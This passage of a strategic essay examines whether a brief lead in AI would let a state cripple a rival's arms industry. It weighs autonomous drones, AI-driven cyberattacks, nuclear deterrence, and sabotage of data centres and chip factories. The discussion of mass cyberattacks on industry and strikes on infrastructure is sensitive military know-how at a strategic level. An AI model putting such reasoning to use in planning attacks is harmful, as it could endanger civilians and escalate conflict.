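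A lead in AI could greatly reduce the number of drones needed. The hypothetical campaign against 1,000 Chinese sites required a million drones a year, assuming that a tenth of them arrived and that each aim point took five hits. If autonomy raised the share that arrive to half and better aim cut the hits needed to two, the campaign would require 80,000 drones a year. That is about 220 a day, fewer than Ukraine was launching in August 2026.

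These figures are probably too generous to the attacker. Better aim can't make an 18 kg warhead break through a factory roof and wreck a heavy machine tool. The defender can also put AI into cheap interceptors, which would bring back down the share of drones that arrive. Even 80,000 drones need motors, batteries, explosives and launch sites within range. Experts interviewed for *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) said that low-cost weapons would not immediately fix the shortage.

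Such weapons may not need the best AI, in which case a lead in AI would give little advantage. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, report that Ukraine uses large numbers of small models, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These small models run on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than the H200, a data-centre chip. Gupta and Reddie also describe a Chinese dataset made to train AI to recognise radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. A rival with weaker AI but many more drone factories might therefore gain more from autonomy than the leader. The leader's advantage would be larger if coordinating thousands of drones required much more capable systems, but nobody has shown this in war.

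### Attacks through software

A cyberattack needs almost no factories, and once the attacker has written the software, copying it is free. Cyberattacks are therefore the method that best suits a state with good AI and weak industry. Two well-known cyberattacks give some idea of how much output the target can lose.

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, even though the plant was not connected to the internet. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the worm had destroyed about 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges, and the security firm Kaspersky thought it might have delayed an Iranian bomb by five years or more.

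*Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) found the evidence that the Stuxnet worm set back Iran's nuclear programme circumstantial and inconclusive. Its author, Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London, used the inventories kept by international nuclear inspectors. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, these showed that the Iranian plant's performance rose every year, including the period when Stuxnet was supposedly wrecking it. She concluded that the worm may even have helped Iran, because Iran became more careful about security while the rest of the world believed the programme had suffered a major setback.

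Rising output doesn't prove that Stuxnet had no effect, just as it didn't prove that the bombing of Germany had none. Barzashka accepts that growth might have been faster without the worm. If Iran lost 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges and took six months to replace them, it would have lost about 6 percent of a year's output, which steady growth could easily hide. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. This shows less about Stuxnet's effect than it seems to, because a stockpile grows as long as any production continues. The Cato Institute also quotes the researcher Jon Lindsay, who thinks Stuxnet caused "at best" a temporary slow-down. That seems about right, and it makes the five-year estimate very hard to defend.

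The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, one of Britain's largest carmakers, had a much clearer effect. The company shut down its computer systems after hackers got in, and its factories stopped on 1 September 2025. They began to restart on 8 October and were back to normal in mid-November. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British organisation that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the shutdown cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected over 5,000 organisations, many of them suppliers. The Office for National Statistics found that British motor vehicle output fell by nearly 29 percent in September, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP growth.

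The attack damaged no machines, yet it kept Jaguar Land Rover's factories shut more than three times as long as the first American raid shut the fuel works at Leuna. But the five weeks of lost production were only about a tenth of a year's output, and a carmaker can recover some of that later with overtime. The attack cost about 0.06 percent of Britain's annual GDP. A peacetime company also has good reasons to restart slowly and check every system. An arms plant in wartime would probably accept more risk and restart sooner.

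### Better AI hackers

By December 2026, AI systems had become very good at hacking. Between July and September that year, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, although the companies said there was no immediate threat. The American government learned of the weaknesses before the public did, so a country with a lead in AI could get a head start in using such discoveries. These cases show that AI can find ways into computer systems, but not how long it could keep a factory shut.

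Several things limit the damage from cyberattacks. Most leave the machines intact, so a company with good backups can restore its software in days or weeks. Many factories keep their machine controls on separate networks, which an attacker has to reach in some other way. Each attack also tends to reveal the weakness it used, which defenders everywhere can then fix. If each recovery took five weeks, keeping a plant shut half the time would require a new successful attack an average of five weeks after each restart.

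Defenders can use AI to find the same weaknesses first. They have an advantage because they can examine their own software and networks from the inside. But the repairs are hard to install. Updating a chemical plant's controls may require shutting the plant down, so owners often run old software for years. An attacker with a few months' lead could use weaknesses that the defender's AI has found but nobody has had time to fix.

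AI might make the largest difference by allowing an attack on thousands of plants at once. Breaking into that many different networks used to take more skilled people than any government had, but a state with enough computing power could use thousands of AI agents instead. If every steelworks, power station and railway stopped on the same day, none would have spare capacity to cover for the others. There would be too few specialists to restore every system at once, and some plants could not restart until others supplied them with power or gas. Recovery might then take months rather than weeks.

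Nobody has tried an attack on this scale, and it would be hard to prepare in secret. Suppose an attacker has hidden access to 1,000 plants, and each plant has a 0.1 percent chance a month of discovering it. The chance that no plant discovers it is 37 percent after one month and about 0.25 percent after six. One discovery could lead to a search of all the other plants. The attacker would therefore have to prepare quickly, and couldn't rehearse the attack on the real plants without giving it away.

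The effect might also come at the wrong time. If a country makes 100 missiles a month and has 4,000 in stock, five weeks without production would mean about 115 fewer missiles, less than 3 percent of the stock. That would hardly matter in a short war, and in a long war the plants would recover. A cyberattack would be more useful against railways, ports or fuel pipelines while an army is trying to move. This could be very valuable, but it would delay the enemy's forces and do little to reduce its industrial output.

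### AI in the defender's factories

The rival would also use AI to keep its factories running, and it would not need the world's best system to do so. Gupta and Reddie point out that Chinese firms have trained state-of-the-art models on chips that comply with American export controls. A model a year behind the leader's may be good enough to plan repairs. The rival also knows its own plants, stocks and workers, which the attacker has to guess at.

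AI could help crews find faults, order the right parts and decide which repairs to do first. In the invented industry with 100 plants, attacks that put 34 percent of capacity offline cut output by 12 percent. If AI halved the repair time, 21 percent of capacity would be offline. The industry's idle plants could cover that, so output would not fall. Halving the repair time is optimistic, however, because much of it is spent clearing rubble and waiting for equipment, which software would do little to shorten.

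Faster redesign might help more. German engineers took months to replace ball bearings in their designs, and AI could produce and check many alternatives in days. If faster redesign raised the elasticity of substitution from 0.1 to 0.5, halving the supply of an input that makes up 5 percent of costs would reduce output by about 5 percent instead of 30 percent. A factory would still have to retool and test the new part. The gain would be small for materials that have no good substitute, such as the concentrated nitric acid that explosives makers need.

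Dispersed industry may benefit most from AI. AI can do much of the planning that took extra workers in Germany's scattered aircraft plants, and it can find another route when a bridge or railway is unusable. It could also help small workshops make parts that used to need experienced machinists. But the parts would still have to be delivered, so a dispersed industry would stop if attacks cut its transport for long enough.

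AI would probably help the attacker more at the start of a war, because the attacker can prepare in secret and choose when to strike. After the first attacks, the defender can study the actual damage and has a strong reason to let AI reorganise its industry.

### How long would the lead have to last?

A lead of "mere months" may be long enough for some of these methods but not for others. The times in the table are rough judgements.

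| Method | What it needs besides AI | Time before it has much effect | How long the lead has to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Weapons already in stock | Weeks | As long as the rival keeps rebuilding |
| Autonomous weapons | Factories, parts and bases in range | One to several years | Until the weapons are ready, and until the rival matches them |
| Cyberattack | Secret access to many networks | Months | Until the attack, and again before each new one |
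| Robot factories | Robots, machine tools and electricity | Several years | Until the leader makes more than the rival |

Better targeting can begin almost at once, but it only improves the use of weapons the leading country already has, and in an attack on China those could run out within weeks. Autonomous weapons take longer because the country has to build them. Ukraine tripled its production of long-range drones within a year, but it had an experienced drone industry and bought many parts from China. A country starting with few factories and no Chinese parts would probably need two years or more.

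A lead of a few months is long enough only for a cyberattack, which may be why Aschenbrenner puts hacking first for so short a lead. If most of the cyberattack's effects wore off within weeks or months, the leader would have to make a lasting gain in that time with the forces it already had. An attack on industry alone would hurt the rival for a year, by which time it might have caught up in AI.

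## Could the rival deter the attack or answer it in kind?

Germany, Japan, North Vietnam and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when their industry was bombed. China had just over 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and is on course to have more than 1,000, according to Pentagon findings summarised in Erickson (2025).

An attacker may want only to slow arms production, but the leaders of the country under attack have to infer the attacker's aim from what they see, and they may get it wrong. *Keeping a U.S.-China Conflict over Taiwan Under the Nuclear Threshold*, a RAND study (Geist, Beauchamp-Mustafaga et al., 2024), gives a hypothetical example. During a long war over Taiwan, the United States decides to bomb a plant near Beijing that makes parts for munitions. It first destroys the air defences around the city, which also protect the government. China's leaders might assume that the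 bombers are coming for them, because Chinese military writers have studied US attempts to kill Iraq's leaders in 1991 and 2003. They might then use a nuclear weapon before they know the real target.

The RAND team thinks the choice of targets is the most important thing the United States can control. In this example, the United States could instead bomb two of the plant's suppliers elsewhere, though that might take more flights and munitions. Planners can make such swaps when they have a handful of targets, but they would soon run out of alternatives if they had 1,000.

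### Chinese and Russian doctrine

*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper, repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". The Pentagon doubts this promise and thinks China might use them first if conventional attacks endangered its nuclear forces, or if defeat over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's survival, according to *China's expanding nuclear arsenal* in The Nation (Thailand).

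A classified Chinese training manual from 2004 has fed American doubts. Kulacki (2014), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, translated the section that matters. It lists four situations in which the missile forces should threaten nuclear attack, if ordered to, against an enemy using only conventional weapons:

- attacks on nuclear power plants
- attacks on targets such as large dams, which would endanger many people
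- heavy attacks on the capital, other cities, or political and economic centres
- a war going so badly that it threatens the nation's survival

A broad campaign against Chinese industry would almost certainly create the third situation and might create the fourth.

Kulacki reads this as a plan to bluff. The manual restates the no-first-use policy two pages later, and at the time China had a small arsenal that it kept off alert. He thinks the bluff could still work, because American leaders distrust the policy and could not be sure that China would keep control of its missiles in a crisis. His reading of the 2004 manual was convincing, but it is a weaker guide today because China has many more warheads and says it is improving its early warning and rapid response.

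Russia has openly set a lower threshold for using nuclear weapons. Its *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The 2020 version required a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The new conditions for possible nuclear use also include a massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across the Russian border.

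### Destroyed industry as a measure of deterrence

In the 1960s, American planners defined the damage needed to deter the Soviet Union partly by how much industry it would lose. Their standard, called "assured destruction", required enough nuclear forces to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 percent of Soviet industry, even after a Soviet first strike. *Editorial Note*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, gives the Pentagon's estimates that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15 percent of the population and destroy 59 percent of industry, and that 200 would kill 21 percent and destroy 72 percent. The industrial target was easier to meet because industry was more concentrated than the population.

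A conventional campaign that destroyed half of China's industry would thus do one of the two things that American officials thought would deter the Soviet Union. It would kill far fewer people than a nuclear attack and take much longer, so China's leaders probably wouldn't consider the two equivalent, but they could hardly see the campaign as part of a limited war.

China could also answer such a campaign with just a few nuclear-armed missiles or bombers. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated the damage each superpower could do to the other's oil refineries with only ten missiles or bombers. The office chose refineries because they were few, easy to wreck and slow to rebuild, which are much the same qualities that make a target a bottleneck.

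| | Soviet attack on the United States | American attack on the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 10 | 10 |
| Warheads | 80, of 1 megaton | 73, of 40 or 170 kilotons |
| Refining capacity destroyed | 64% | 73% |
| Deaths if all warheads burst in the air | Over 5 million | 0.8–1.5 million |

Ukraine needed thousands of drones and many months to cut Russian refining by about 40 percent. In the 1979 study, 73 warheads did far more damage within an hour. The Office of Technology Assessment expected rebuilding to take years, and thought running a typical refinery harder could raise its output by only 4 percent. The calculation assumes that every warhead works and hits its target, but an attacker could make up for failures by launching a few more missiles. China has over seven times as many warheads as either attack used, though not all of them can reach the United States.

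### Could AI take away the deterrent?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that AI would give a state a decisive military advantage only on two conditions. The leader's forces would have to improve so suddenly that rivals had no time to catch up or interfere. AI would also have to undermine a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate, because the United States can't impose its will on a state that can still destroy American cities. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that AI will do this, an assumption they take from those who want the United States to race for superintelligence, and ask what would follow.

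Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways AI might undermine a country's nuclear deterrent. It could find submarines that now hide at sea and the mobile launchers that China and Russia move around on land. It could also help design a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

Each of these would have to work almost perfectly. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of 600 warheads and missile defences stopped 90 percent of the remaining 30, three would still arrive. To bring the expected number down to 0.1, both the strike and the defence would have to be about 99 percent effective. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have to risk losing cities on the basis of a simulation.

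The rival can also counter the leader's improvements for less than they cost. It can build more warheads, add decoys, or prepare to launch as soon as it detects an attack. The leader would need sensors across oceans and many interceptors, and it is short of the factories to make them. An AI system that found a way to disable the rival's launch orders through software would avoid this problem, but the rival could give its submarine crews advance orders to follow if they lost contact.

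AI therefore seems unlikely to remove China's deterrent within a few years, although an unexpected discovery could change that. Anyone who bombs China's factories will probably have to do so while China can still retaliate.

### Ukraine's strikes on a nuclear power

The best evidence that nuclear weapons don't deter attacks on industry comes from Russia, which hasn't used a nuclear weapon even though Ukraine has struck deep inside the country for years. Ukraine has hit the Votkinsk plant, which makes intercontinental missiles, and in June 2025 it hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. It struck the Bryansk chip factory with British-supplied missiles, and under Russia's doctrine, an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support counts as a joint attack. Hundreds of drones crossing the border in a day could also count as a massed launch under the doctrine.

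The wording of Russia's doctrine has therefore been a poor guide to what Russia does. That may be deliberate, since one of the doctrine's principles is to keep adversaries uncertain about when Russia would use nuclear weapons. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish research institute PISM, judged that the lower threshold was meant to intimidate NATO and did not make nuclear use in Ukraine more likely, and two years later that judgement looks right.

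Nuclear use would be more likely in a war between the United States and China than it has been in Ukraine's campaign against Russia. Ukraine's campaign grew slowly, so Russia had no obvious reason to escalate on any particular day, whereas an American campaign would have to begin with heavy attacks on air defences. China also has to worry that the United States might try to destroy its nuclear forces, which Ukraine can't do to Russia, especially because some American bombers can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Finally, China's leaders might face a defeat that threatened their rule, as Russia's have not, if they were losing a war over Taiwan and their industry at the same time.

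Unlike Ukraine, however, the United States has nuclear weapons and could answer a Chinese nuclear strike with a much larger one. RAND analysts quoted in *Reconsidering Attacks on Mainland China* thought China was unlikely to use nuclear weapons first, even in a long and desperate war. They thought the United States could reduce the risk further by limiting attacks on the mainland.

China would probably not answer the first bombed factory with a nuclear weapon. The risk of a nuclear response grows as the campaign succeeds, because success would threaten the survival of the state. An article in War on the Rocks describes the problem of finding a "sweet spot" of targets valuable enough to influence Beijing but not so valuable that hitting them causes escalation. It recommends concentrating on defeating the invasion instead. For an attack on industry, the sweet spot may not exist, since losing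 a few plants would hardly affect China and losing most of them would risk escalation.

### Data centres and chip factories

China could also answer without nuclear weapons by attacking what the American lead in AI depends on. The ratings in the table are rough judgements of how well three types of target meet the five conditions for a bottleneck.

| Target | Few sites | Hard to replace | Slow to repair | Small stocks | Forces need it at once |
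|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI data centres | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Power plants that supply them | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Advanced chip factories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

Nobody can store computing power, so a data centre's output stops as soon as it loses electricity or cooling. But its owner can keep copies of an AI model elsewhere and run them on other chips. Destroying the largest sites would therefore delay the next model much more than it would limit use of the current one. If the armed forces had priority on the remaining chips, they might notice little difference at first.

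Iran has already attacked data centres. On 1 March 2026 it hit two belonging to Amazon in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026). The damage caused outages across the region. A month later Iran named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets, and then threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates. It did not carry out these threats.

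The strikes showed that drones can put data centres out of service. But regional outages are a poor measure of lasting damage, and no public figures show how much computing capacity Iran destroyed or how long repairs took. The attacker still has a large cost advantage. $30 billion would buy over 850,000 drones at $35,000 each, the price of the American LUCAS drone.

Data centres in the United States are harder to reach. China's DF-27, a conventional missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km, can hit parts of the American homeland, according to The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report*. But Northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centres, is almost 10,000 km from the nearest point in China, beyond the DF-27's range. Submarines could get closer, and *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (2021) discusses a Chinese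 class that might threaten Alaska, Hawaii and possibly the west coast. China could also use cyberattacks, or launch drones from inside the United States, as Ukraine did in Russia when it hit the bombers.

Chip factories are the easiest of these targets for China to reach. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese mainland. In a war over the island, China could stop production by bombing the plants, cutting their electricity or blocking shipments of fuel and materials. American export controls already keep many of the best chips from China, so China would lose less than the United States.

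The effect would come slowly because chips already in data centres can run for years, but an AI leader would need new ones to keep its lead. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make advanced chips at home. New plants take years to build, so until enough are running, a war with China could stop much of the growth in computing power that the American lead depends on.

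### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that threats against data centres could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Each state would know this in advance, so none would try.

They describe steps that escalate from spying to secret tampering with training data or chips, and then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants. If those failed, a rival could bomb the data centres or threaten other assets. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary. The leader couldn't easily escape by moving underground, because a buried data centre takes three to five times as long to build and one large enough would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. To keep sabotage from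 turning into war, they want states to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

The proposal has several serious weaknesses:

- **The penalty is mild.** Nuclear retaliation destroys a country, but sabotage costs it a project, which it can restart from copies. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, which probably did little lasting harm to Iran's nuclear programme.
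- **Nobody knows where the line is.** A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves by degrees, and the same data centre can serve office workers or design weapons. A rival could act too late or attack a harmless project.
- **The rival has to strike first.** A nuclear power can wait until an enemy attacks it. A state relying on sabotage has to act before the other side finishes, which rewards haste.
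- **The victim can hit back.** Bombing a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on the United States, and the war that followed might not stay limited to computers.

Sabotage looks better suited to slowing a rival than to deterring one. The threat still matters, because even a delay of a few months is significant if the leader is only a few months ahead.

Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, which they think states could verify because such a large project would be hard to hide. They model the choice as a "trust dilemma". In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above one in nine (10p > 2p + 1 − p). This threshold depends heavily on the value of racing alone.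 If that were worth 9 points instead of 2, the chance would have to be above one in two. Someone who believes that a lead in AI would decide everything might value it even more, and would then be very hard to reassure.

### Acting before the attack

The missiles or drones for a campaign against Chinese industry would take years to build, and China would see them in American budgets and factories long before they were ready. It could use the time to disperse plants, fill depots and add warheads. The Third Front was a similar effort, but China could be more selective now by duplicating the few arms plants whose loss would hurt it most.

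The rival could also strike first, at American bases and missile depots in the Pacific or at the computing behind the AI lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state which expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack data centres and chip factories while it still can. They cite a war game in which states that fell behind in the race for advanced AI regularly resorted to force. Secrecy would increase the risk, since an AI project concentrated in one guarded place is easier to destroy in a single attack.

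Real governments have been more cautious than players in war games, who don't have to live with the result. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.
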